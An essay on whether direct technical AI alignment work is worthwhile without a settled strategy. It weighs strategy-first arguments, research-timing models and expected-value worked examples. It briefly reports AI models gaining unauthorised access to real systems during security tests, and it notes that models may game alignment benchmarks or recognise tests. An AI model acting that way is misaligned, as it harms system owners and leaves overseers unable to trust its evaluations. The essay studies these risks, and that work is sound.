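# Whether direct technical work on AI alignment is worthwhile without a settled strategy

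## Direct work, strategy and the claim in dispute

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The problem exists because developers train a large network on examples and on rewards for good results, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the training can leave it with tendencies that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, and they reached the internet because the test environment was misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow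 task.

Much of the field worries about a larger version of the same problem, called loss of control, in which a system far more capable than people pursues an unintended aim and nobody can any longer correct it or shut it down. In an essay series on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. In "victory", people avoid loss of control and still get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, while in "costly non-failure" they avoid it by giving up some of those benefits.

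Direct work is technical research, theoretical or experimental, meant to solve part of the alignment problem. One example is interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, for instance to find out whether it has an aim that its answers do not reveal. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research, which is about what goal to pursue, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan. Whether to prioritize slowing the race between AI developers is a strategic question, and how to build enough trust between the American and Chinese governments to slow it is a tactical one.

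Most people who do direct work cannot name an agreed plan that their results will fit into. Whether the work is still worthwhile depends on what exactly is missing and on how strong a claim is meant by "worthwhile".

### What "no settled strategy" can mean

A settled strategy is a plan that sets out which actions help, in what order and why, and that most of the people who must carry it out accept. The field may lack one because researchers disagree about the technical approach, because developers and governments have no common plan, or because people disagree about what an aligned AI should be used for. All three problems come up in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), an essay on what a project would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the problem-solving range of a person) without disaster.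 Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment.

Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wanted to align the earliest powerful systems to a single limited task. Their usual example is putting two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without causing a disaster. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this was the easier target. Kosoy argued that "undesirable side effects" is a much more complex idea than it sounds, whereas the idea of an agent's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent acts to raise) probably has a short mathematical description. An AI that works out what people want and pursues it might then be easier to specify than one that fetches strawberries safely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows a human utility function, and that developers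 would have to extract preferences about situations far outside experience from human raters, whom a clever system can fool. A researcher who agreed with Kosoy would spend the next five years on quite different mathematics from one who agreed with Yudkowsky.

The lack of a plan for developers and governments is a separate matter. Carlsmith lists the intermediate goals that different people pursue. On Carlsmith's understanding, MIRI's leadership wants a global pause on frontier development first and then "enhanced human labor", meaning people with technologically improved abilities or detailed computer emulations of human brains. Others want AI systems that can safely do alignment research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises standards across the industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,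 2026) reprints Amodei's defence of this theory against the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its retreat from a unilateral commitment to slow or stop. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's own view is that Anthropic looks good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods. The disagreement over plans is therefore partly about how hard the technical problem is and partly about how much political will each plan can count on.

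People also disagree about how to use an aligned system. Bensinger and Yudkowsky would use the first one to stop anyone else from building a destructive AI, which would give humanity time to decide about the long run. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, objected that this amounts to designing an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone and working out afterwards what to do with that power. Porter preferred to aim directly for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

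Disputes about approach weaken the case for direct work more than disputes about use. Porter granted, in the same exchange, that MIRI's research on simpler forms of alignment was also relevant to the more ambitious target, so a good deal of technical work can be worthwhile despite a dispute about use. On approach, Bensinger held that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was making optimistic assumptions, for instance that the first pivotal AI systems will be safe by default, and that their research could not be useful in the world MIRI expected. If that was right, most of the direct work of 2022 was worth very little. But this was the judgement of one camp, whose leaders considered their own past research a failure and had no new direction they wanted to bet on.

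### How far the field is from clarity

Rozendal and colleagues offer a way to measure the gap. With strategic clarity, they write, we would know:

1. who the relevant actors are;
2. what actions are available;
3. how the future might develop from those actions;
4. what good sequences of actions (plans) are;
5. how best to prioritise between plans;
6. that we have not missed any important considerations.

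The further a field is from this ideal, the greater its strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether each available action helps, does nothing or does harm. The three wrote about existential risk in general (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential), and they judged that people had only a basic understanding of every item.

The test gives a mixed result for alignment in late 2026. The actors are fairly clear: a small number of companies, the governments that could restrain them, and the outside groups that evaluate their models. Carlsmith's long list of possible actions ranges from formal verification of AI systems to a regime in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The difficulties begin with the test's third item. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a period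 of months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their own successors will suddenly become able to overpower states. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Written plans exist. In 2017 MIRI published one that worked backwards from a good long-run future through eight steps to something researchers could do immediately, which was to steer the field towards AI designs that are easier to understand and align. Bensinger reported that by 2022 MIRI's leadership thought its research was going too slowly for the time left. The plan had a complete sequence of steps, but that didn't prevent a wrong guess about the pace of one of them. The dispute between Amodei and Calvin shows how far people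 are from agreeing on how to rank the plans. Nobody can be certain of meeting the sixth item, so it is better to treat the list as a scale than as a pass-or-fail test. The list also doesn't require agreement among the companies and governments that have to act, so one well-informed person could satisfy all six items while the strategy remained unsettled.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents, and that some researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development itself. But there are no shared technical standards that would make such restraint last, and in Cotra's view the companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

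The most detailed of those claims come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its argument on misalignment has four linked steps: the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

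METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed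 in November and drew on much wider access to company data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. Direct work widens the safety range, and restraint holds back the frontier. Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mainly by where the frontier stood in July, and had much less evidence that the safety range was wide. The frontier keeps moving, so that reassurance will not last long and something has to replace it. It is still an open question whether that should be more direct work, more restraint or a better plan.

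### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that direct work is worthwhile without a settled strategy can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often defend one meaning and attack another.

The weakest version of the claim is that some people should do direct work now. Even Rozendal and colleagues, whose main aim is to have strategy research prioritized, would put some resources into more concrete research and some into carrying out plans, partly because trying things can reduce the uncertainty. To reject this version outright, a critic would have to show that nearly all direct work does more harm than good. Bensinger made a much stronger claim, calling the attempt to solve alignment directly "the most useful thing the world can be doing right now". Since nobody knows in advance which directions will work, Bensinger argued, hundreds of people should try hundreds of angles,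 and much of the field can then move to whichever does best.

A stronger version of the claim is that the next person or dollar should go to direct work. Judging it requires comparing projects by expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up. Suppose a full success is worth 100 units. A long shot with a 5% chance of success, whose result would help however AI turns out, has an expected value of 5. A safer project has a 50% chance of success, but its result helps only if some optimistic assumption about AI is true. If the assumption has a 4% chance of being true, the safer project is worth 0.5 × 0.04 × 100 = 2, less than the long shot. At 20% it is worth 10, more than the long shot, and at 10% the two are equal. Bensinger's stated preference for unlikely directions that would help "in mainline reality" is in effect a bet that this probability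 is low. Someone more hopeful about AI can do the same calculation correctly and choose the safer project. Expected value can also be negative. A project with a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and a 40% chance of losing 20 has an expected value of −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

The marginal value of a person's work is the good it adds to what will be done anyway. Suppose the first person to do direct work adds 10 units, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1. These diminishing returns occur because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Suppose also that the first strategist adds 8 units and the second 4. If three people already do direct work and nobody does strategy, direct work has produced 19 units, but a fourth technical researcher would add only 1, while a first strategist would add 8. Four people split evenly between the two would produce 28 units, against 20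 if all four did direct work. So the weak version of the claim can be true while the marginal version is false. In a field crowded with strategists, the next person could easily add more by doing direct work.

Real cases are more complicated than this. Returns can rise before they fall, as Rozendal and colleagues expect in a young field where early results help later researchers choose their questions. People are also less interchangeable than dollars. A good experimentalist may add 3 units by running experiments and almost nothing by writing about geopolitics, even when the average newcomer would do more good as a strategist. The standard of comparison still applies. As Carlsmith puts it, the aim is to improve civilisation's competence on the margin in the ways with the highest expected value, rather than to guarantee safety however hard the problem proves to be.

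The strongest version of the claim is that people who can do direct work should leave strategy to others. In the 2022 exchange, Porter wrote, "Leave the techno-military strategizing to the national security elites of the world." Porter argued that people who want to create an ethical superintelligence should concentrate on designing one, although they cannot avoid strategy completely. This division of labour is sensible because few people who are good at the mathematics of agency are also good at arms control, and working on arms control would leave them less time for the mathematics.

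Bensinger answered that researchers have to choose between lines of research, and that facts about the wider world bear on the choice. For example, Porter wanted researchers to work out the theory of extrapolated volition before AGI arrived. Bensinger could imagine endorsing that if AGI were more than 200 years away, but thought 8 or 25 years much more likely, and so wanted them to work on limited tasks first. Porter also expected AGI very soon, but disagreed with Bensinger about how quickly the theory could be finished with help from AI, and whether any small group could be trusted to keep the world stable in the meantime. Porter's advice to technical researchers depends on these strategic judgements. Researchers can leave treaties and export controls to others, but choosing which problem to work on requires some view of how the future is likely to go, and researchers who don't form their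 own will be relying on someone else's.

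## The case for settling strategy first

If every choice of research problem depends on some view of how the future will go, it seems sensible to work on that view first. The best-known argument for doing so comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability and the dangers it might bring. In a passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote at the start of their own case, Bostrom calls strategic analysis especially valuable because "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning whether more of them would help or hurt. Someone who knows that a project helps, but not how much, risks wasting effort, whereas someone who has the sign wrong does more damage by working harder. A little analysis that reveals the sign can therefore be worth more than a great deal of the work itself.

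In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom illustrated the point with a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The calculation may be correct, but it no longer matters much, because the hiker may be walking the wrong way. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, an idea or fact that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it.

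Crucial considerations can also come in a sequence that keeps reversing the answer, as with the question of whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, though, irresponsible people will develop it anyway, which favors funding again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare. On the other hand, nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, so an early start may allow the most preparation. Yet superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the reverse, so it would be better for AI to come first, which is a reason to oppose the funding. But opposing it would alienate the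 scientists whose cooperation might make the technology safer.

Bostrom stopped there, but he saw no reason to think that further considerations would stop reversing the conclusion. The example supports doing more analysis, since anyone who acted on the first consideration could be doing harm. It is also a reason not to expect too much from analysis, because two strategists who stop one step apart will give opposite advice.

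Bostrom suggested avoiding hasty action, especially action that nobody can undo, and investing in finding the missing considerations. But Bostrom did not tell technical researchers to wait. In the same talk, Bostrom guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, could not tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad, and wanted faster progress on the control problem, which is roughly the alignment problem for superintelligent systems. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book puts strategic analysis and building a capable community first, and lists technical safety work among the other things that might be cost-effective.

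In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the field was short of "disentanglement research". This work takes questions that are too vague and interlocked for anyone to make progress on and breaks them into pieces that ordinary researchers can study. One such question is which paths to advanced AI are plausible. A good answer would let people say that a given policy helps if AI improves gradually but not if it improves suddenly. Very few people seemed able to do this work, and Flynn knew of no way to identify them except by their past successes.

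Flynn argued that most work on AI policy had to wait until strategy researchers made progress. Flynn thought nobody knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong start would be hard to reverse, Flynn argued, because a legislature rarely passes the exact opposite of a law it has just passed. Flynn considered only three or four recommendations safe to make to governments straight away, the first of which was to fund safety research. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed.

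### Research levels and the S-curve

Rozendal and colleagues use the same intuition in their model of how research fields grow. The model puts values research at the top, followed by strategy research, tactics research and implementation, and each level supplies questions to the one below. When a field skips strategy research, people working at the lower levels still act on a strategy, but it is unstated and usually crude, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that".

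Most direct alignment work would count as tactics or implementation in this scheme. Some of it would also count as "informing research", meaning research into what the world is like, which is useful at every level.

The model's central claim is that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Progress is slow at first because research at the level above has not yet shown which questions matter, and because the questions are tangled in the way Flynn described. Progress speeds up once those constraints ease, because fewer projects turn out to be irrelevant and each success suggests several new questions. Eventually researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has, or belong to the level below, so further effort should move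 down a level.

Suppose the total value of strategy research after each of six years is 1, 3, 8, 14, 17 and 18 units, so the yearly gains are 1, 2, 5, 6, 3 and 1. If a year of tactics research would always add 2 units, the sixth year should go to tactics. As a rule of thumb, Rozendal and colleagues recommend working at the highest level where new information could still change the answers a good deal, and in 2019 they thought that level was strategy.

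The numbers also show why the rule is hard to apply. The first year of strategy research adds less than a year of tactics would, but a field that stopped there would never reach the years worth 5 and 6. A year worth 1 unit looks much the same at the start of the curve as at the end. So when strategy research produces little, one person can reasonably conclude that the field is young and should persist, and another that it has hit questions it can't answer.

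Their other reason for putting strategy first is that early action can do lasting harm. People who approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, can make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously later. Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research is safer because its recommendations are general and far from implementation, which leaves more chances to catch a mistake. They acknowledge that it can also do harm by publicising new ways of causing a catastrophe, or by overstating the uncertainty, which can hold back careful people while careless ones take the lead. They also used their post to argue for founding Convergence, a strategy research organisation, and to ask donors to fund more groups like it.

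### What advice is worth

Whether a team should wait for strategic advice depends partly on how much value the project would lose in the meantime. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Starting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If a strategist could first tell the team for certain which case holds, the team would go ahead only in the good one, and the expected value would rise to 0.6 × 10 = 6. But the project may be worth less after the delay. If it keeps a fraction *d* of its value, waiting is worth 6*d*, which is more than 2.8 only when *d* is above about 47%.

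Real advice is less reliable. Suppose the strategist is right 70% of the time, whichever case holds. The team then goes ahead in 70% of the good cases and 30% of the bad ones, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 8 = 3.24. Waiting for this advice is better than starting now only if the delay leaves more than 86% of the value. Below about 65% accuracy, even free, instant advice is worth nothing, because the project would still have a positive expected value after a warning and a sensible team would go ahead anyway.

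The size of the possible loss makes a large difference:

| Value if the project goes wrong | Start at once | Perfect advice first | Advice right 70% of the time first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2.8 | 6; pays if delay leaves over 47% | 3.24; pays if delay leaves over 86% |
| 0 | 6 | 6; only saves wasted effort | 4.2 if followed, so better ignored |
| −20 | −2 | 6; pays after any delay that leaves some value | 1.8; pays after any delay that leaves some value |

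If the worst outcome is that the work proves useless, the only benefit of advice is the effort it saves. If the worst outcome is a loss of 20, nobody should start without advice, and waiting for it loses nothing because the alternative is not to do the project at all.

The example assumes that the team must either start or wait, but the strategists and the engineers are often different people, and the engineers can begin while the strategists are still thinking. If the possible loss is again 8, but only a quarter of it has occurred by the time perfect advice arrives and the team can stop, starting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Waiting is then better only if the delay leaves more than 87% of the value, so it matters a great deal whether a step can be undone.

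The case for settling strategy first assumes that technical work done without a strategy could do harm, that working out a strategy would produce good advice, and that delaying technical work would do little damage. The case is much weaker if any one of these assumptions is false.

### Harm, delay and the quality of the advice

Almost all the examples of harm, such as laws that are hard to repeal and officials who stop listening, come from policy and advocacy. Bostrom and Flynn both worried a lot about acting too early, yet they supported technical safety research. Direct work can also backfire, for instance by speeding up capabilities. Bostrom suggested that even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department might be making the world worse by bringing advanced AI slightly closer. But we can infer little about the danger of studying a model's internal workings from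 the danger of lobbying for the wrong law, so anyone who wants direct work to wait has to show separately that it does harm.

Settling strategy first takes time, which was already a weakness of the approach in 2019. Rozendal and colleagues conceded that the more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon, the more likely it is that acting on a current best guess beats building a strategy from the top down. They were unsure how much time there was, but were reluctant to act as if it was short, because hurried measures such as raising the alarm without nuance often do harm later, and because many promising strategies need decades to work. That reluctance is harder to share in late 2026, when, as Cotra argues, nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months.

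But short timelines may also improve the advice. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay in favour of more research on overall priorities, argues that growing evidence for advanced AI within ten years has made such research more tractable. Presumably this is because the near future resembles the present more than the distant future does. In the worked example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers the share of value that must survive the delay from 86% to 67%. Much better advice could therefore justify some waiting, even though waiting loses more value when timelines are short.

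Other people will also keep acting while the strategy is being settled. One commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, who had an inside view of Washington, warned that if AI strategists did nothing, governments would still make policy, only with less thought behind it. Rozendal and colleagues similarly accept that it may be right to step in and limit the damage when others are about to take steps that are hard to reverse, even if it would have been better for nobody to act.

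The most searching criticism of the 2019 model's advice came in a long comment on the post, apparently by the researcher Max Daniel. Daniel agreed that strategic uncertainty was large but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it much. Daniel thought that little useful strategy research could be done without data or tactical work, and that people studying existential risk had already done most of it. In Daniel's view, the remaining questions were either intractable or required close familiarity with a particular setting, such as a government or a company. Given how much effort places like the Future of Humanity Institute had put into strategy research, Daniel would have expected to be able to point to more valuable results from the previous five years. Daniel held this view weakly and knew that people worth taking seriously disagreed.

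Daniel in effect placed desk-based strategy research near the top of the S-curve, while Rozendal and colleagues placed it in the steep part. If Daniel was right, then by Rozendal and colleagues' own rule the next researcher should work at a lower level. Daniel suggested modest factual projects, such as gathering better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, or interviewing American officials to learn what they understood about AI. David Kristoffersson, one of the post's three authors, agreed that strategy research with no data was useless, but thought that a little data-gathering could support a good deal of strategy research.

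Daniel also objected that people can learn from the world without changing it much. Someone who works in a government office for a year without recommending anything gets information at little risk. Rozendal conceded this and said the warning should have been about trying to change things, not interacting with them. This matters for direct work because a small experiment is much closer to a year of watching than to a campaign for a new law.

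In a footnote, Rozendal and colleagues quote different advice from Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe thought people were too unsure which core problems were precise and self-contained enough to focus on. He advised newcomers to "get a feel for the research landscape" rather than look for the most important neglected problem. Rozendal took this to mean that newcomers who look for anything of value soon find out whether they are good at research, and that starting quickly matters more than choosing the right starting point when there are many easy discoveries to make. Newcomers who settle their values, strategy and tactics in strict order before acting don't get that quick feedback.

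### What strategy research has settled since 2019

Daniel said the sceptical view would be wrong if Convergence delivered valuable strategy research within the next few years. Convergence, later known as Convergence Analysis, did publish a follow-up, which divides strategy research into mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling their effects, and choosing between them. The first commenter asked what was new about it. One of the people behind it, speaking personally, answered that making an intuitive idea explicit can be useful in itself, as it often is in economics. That is a fair defence, but the framework doesn't identify which strategy to follow.

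Luke Muehlhauser was better placed to judge, because he led grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy and could fund what strategists recommended. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he had found very little consensus on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk, and about whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with roughly current methods. Consensus may even have shrunk over the previous few years, perhaps because there were more experienced people to disagree.

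Muehlhauser credited some recent research with small gains in clarity. Examples included OpenAI's measurements of how model performance changes with scale, Open Philanthropy's forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, and studies of the semiconductor supply chain by CSET, a Washington research centre. Most of this is closer to the data-heavy research that Daniel wanted than to abstract comparison of plans, and some of it is technical research on AI. Although Open Philanthropy had very little strategic clarity about AI governance, it had still found a few intermediate goals clearly worth pursuing, and Muehlhauser's first example was "particular lines of AI alignment research".

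The gap did not close quickly after that. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people for their views on 53 possible goals and on their overall plan for managing AI, and got 107 replies. Open Philanthropy commissioned it because limited strategic clarity was still a bottleneck. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, a series of posts from the same year, set out fifteen competing views that differed in their assumptions about the technology and in their recommendations. There was some movement by April 2023, when Muehlhauser, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, recalled the earlier doubts, wrote that "much has changed", and listed a dozen policy goals that would probably help. In 2021 Muehlhauser had expected clarity to come partly from research and partly from watching events, so strategists can't take all the credit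 for the change.

Experts have agreed more easily on practices than on plans. GovAI's *New Survey*, a 2023 study from the centre that Dafoe had led, asked 51 experts about 50 safety and governance practices for companies building AGI. A majority agreed with 98% of them. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed, and only 16.2% disagreed with the most disputed item, "avoid capabilities jumps". Such agreement is fairly easy to reach, because a person can approve of fifty practices without saying which should come first or what to give up for them. Still, it means that people with different strategies can often recommend the same next step.

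More recent work has the same pattern. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, describes four broad plans:

- Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow the approach to superintelligence, with ways for each side to check on the other.
- In Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong agreement and spends it on automated alignment research.
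- In Plan C, companies with some concern about alignment try to gain a lead and use it in the same way, with little government involvement.
- Plan D is a race between companies in which the leader is unconcerned and a handful of employees work on the risks.

Marsh ranks Plan A well above the others but thinks it is the least likely. Marsh is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, including a congressional committee on AGI and a register of AI chips.

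Export controls on AI chips show that the sign problem Bostrom described in 2014 remains. A larger American lead could allow more time for safety work and persuade a reluctant China to negotiate. But if both countries are already close to wanting a deal, making the race safer for the United States could reduce its interest in one. Marsh can't say whether the controls do more good than harm, and people at the AI Futures Project disagree.

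The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours now recommends this kind of research, and its guide *Macrostrategy research* notes that the field has no agreed name. In a summary of the guide, Zershaaneh lists several unanswered questions, including what the biggest threats are and which work will matter most.

One response is to look for steps that make sense without settled answers. Fist and Khan take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, arguing that some preparation is justified despite substantial uncertainty about how fast automated AI research would speed up progress. Direct work can be chosen in the same way. Waiting for strategists to agree gains little if a project would help under Plans B and C, can be stopped if it starts to do harm, and would waste a year at worst. Strategists still have not agreed, seven years after the 2019 post.

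## Whether an hour of work is worth more now or later

In the worked examples of waiting for advice, delay was only a loss. But some work is more valuable when done later, because people can see a problem more clearly as it gets closer. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He advised people who wanted to reduce existential risk to spend more of the next decade choosing a direction, building their abilities and recruiting others, and to leave more of the research on specific risks to the decades after that. If Ord was right, direct work on alignment could be valuable in general and still have been a poor use of an hour in 2014. That wouldn't settle whether it is a poor use of an hour in 2026, because much of the time Ord expected to have has passed.

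### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting

Ord uses "nearsightedness" to describe how hard it is to tell which work will help with a distant danger. He gives the example of someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but Ord thinks she exposed herself to bad luck unnecessarily because she could have waited until it was easier to tell which work would help.

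Ord saw several reasons to do some kinds of work early, even though nearsightedness alone would favour putting everything off. One is course setting, which means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. A correction in the first year improves every year that follows. Another is self-improvement, which also brings more benefit when done early. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end, and the earlier an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the more it gains.

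Growth can have an even larger effect. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and recruiting can increase labour by much more than that until a movement has reached the people most likely to join. Ord thought that one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

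Serial depth is the only one of Ord's reasons that directly favours early research. It is the number of research steps that must be done one after another. If a solution needs six steps and each takes two years, the work takes twelve years however many people work on it. Ord was least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, and an early start risks years of work on the wrong problem. Alignment researchers have no agreed list of steps, so they cannot say how long the sequence is, and a wrong guess does much more harm if the sequence turns out to be long.

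Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have "less than a tenth the expected value" of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both comparisons use the same baseline, an early hour of recruiting was worth a hundred early hours of research. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk would arrive.

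Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research might show whether a risk was real or which parts of it to work on, and it might give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. It could also help with fundraising and recruitment, since a movement that stays abstract for too long has trouble keeping its members. He counted these as benefits to direction and growth, so he saw no conflict with his general view. The exceptions cover a lot of direct work. A doctoral student who spends three years looking for hidden aims in a small language model learns how to do research, tells others whether the approach is promising, and may also solve a small piece of the problem.

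The advantage of recruiting also depends heavily on how much time is left. According to Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, from which much early work on AI risk came, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 20% a year, a movement grows a hundredfold in about 25 years, roughly the time Ord expected to have. It grows tenfold in nearly 13 years, and to only two and a half times its size in five. If AI is five years away and research today is worth 60% of research done then, an hour of recruiting is worth about four hours of research today instead of a hundred, before subtracting the time it takes to train the recruits.

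### Preparing for AI that comes early

Ord's advice works only if there is enough time left to follow it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) observed that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early. If AI arrives late, decades of later workers, probably richer and better informed, can also help prepare for it. An extra hour of work may therefore do more good if spent preparing for early AI, even if early arrival is less likely.

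The size of the difference depends on how quickly the returns to work diminish. Cotton-Barratt starts from how little anyone knows about the problem's difficulty. Suppose a solution could take anything from 10 to 1 million researcher-years, with a 20% chance that the figure lies in each tenfold band. The chance of having solved the problem is then 20% after 100 researcher-years, 40% after 1,000, and 60% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes ten times as much work as going from 100 to 1,000. In a separate post, Cotton-Barratt wrote more generally that the expected benefit rises in proportion to the logarithm of the resources, plus a constant.

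If the chance of success is *a* + *c* ln(*x*), where *x* is all the work done before the deadline, then one more unit of work raises that chance by about *c*/*x*. A unit added to a total of 100 is therefore worth ten times as much as a unit added to a total of 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt called the early problem S, for "soon", and the late problem L. S is the case where people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, so by 2035. L is the case where that happens between 2035 and 2085. The value of one more unit of work on S, compared with one more on L, is then:

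v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- *p* is the probability of having to face that problem.
- *n* is how relevant a unit of work done now will turn out to be, after allowing for nearsightedness.
- *r* is the total amount of relevant work, past and future, that the problem will have received by the time people need the answer.

The last fraction has L on top because more total work makes each extra unit worth less. The constant *c* drops out if people are about equally unsure how hard the two problems are. A fuller version of the model keeps *c*, but it makes little difference. If the difficulty of one problem spans six orders of magnitude and that of the other spans three, *c* changes the answer by a factor of two.

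Researchers at the institute gave a median estimate of 0.22 for the first term, meaning they thought early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI. Their median for relevance was 1.5, because it is easier to see what will help with a problem that is nearer in time. Their median for the last term was 10, because they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work. Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates an extra hour on the early problem was worth about three on the late one.

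This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was unrealistic and built a growth model at the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. If the field has done 200 units and somebody adds 2, the total is 1% higher now and at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, a permanent 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The formula therefore depends on *h*, the work already done on each problem, and shortens to p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

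The median estimate of h(L)/h(S) was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this version, an hour on the late problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as an hour on the early one. The growth model is biased towards late AI because it assumes that work keeps compounding for decades without levelling off. Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

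| | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Early against late, no growth** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
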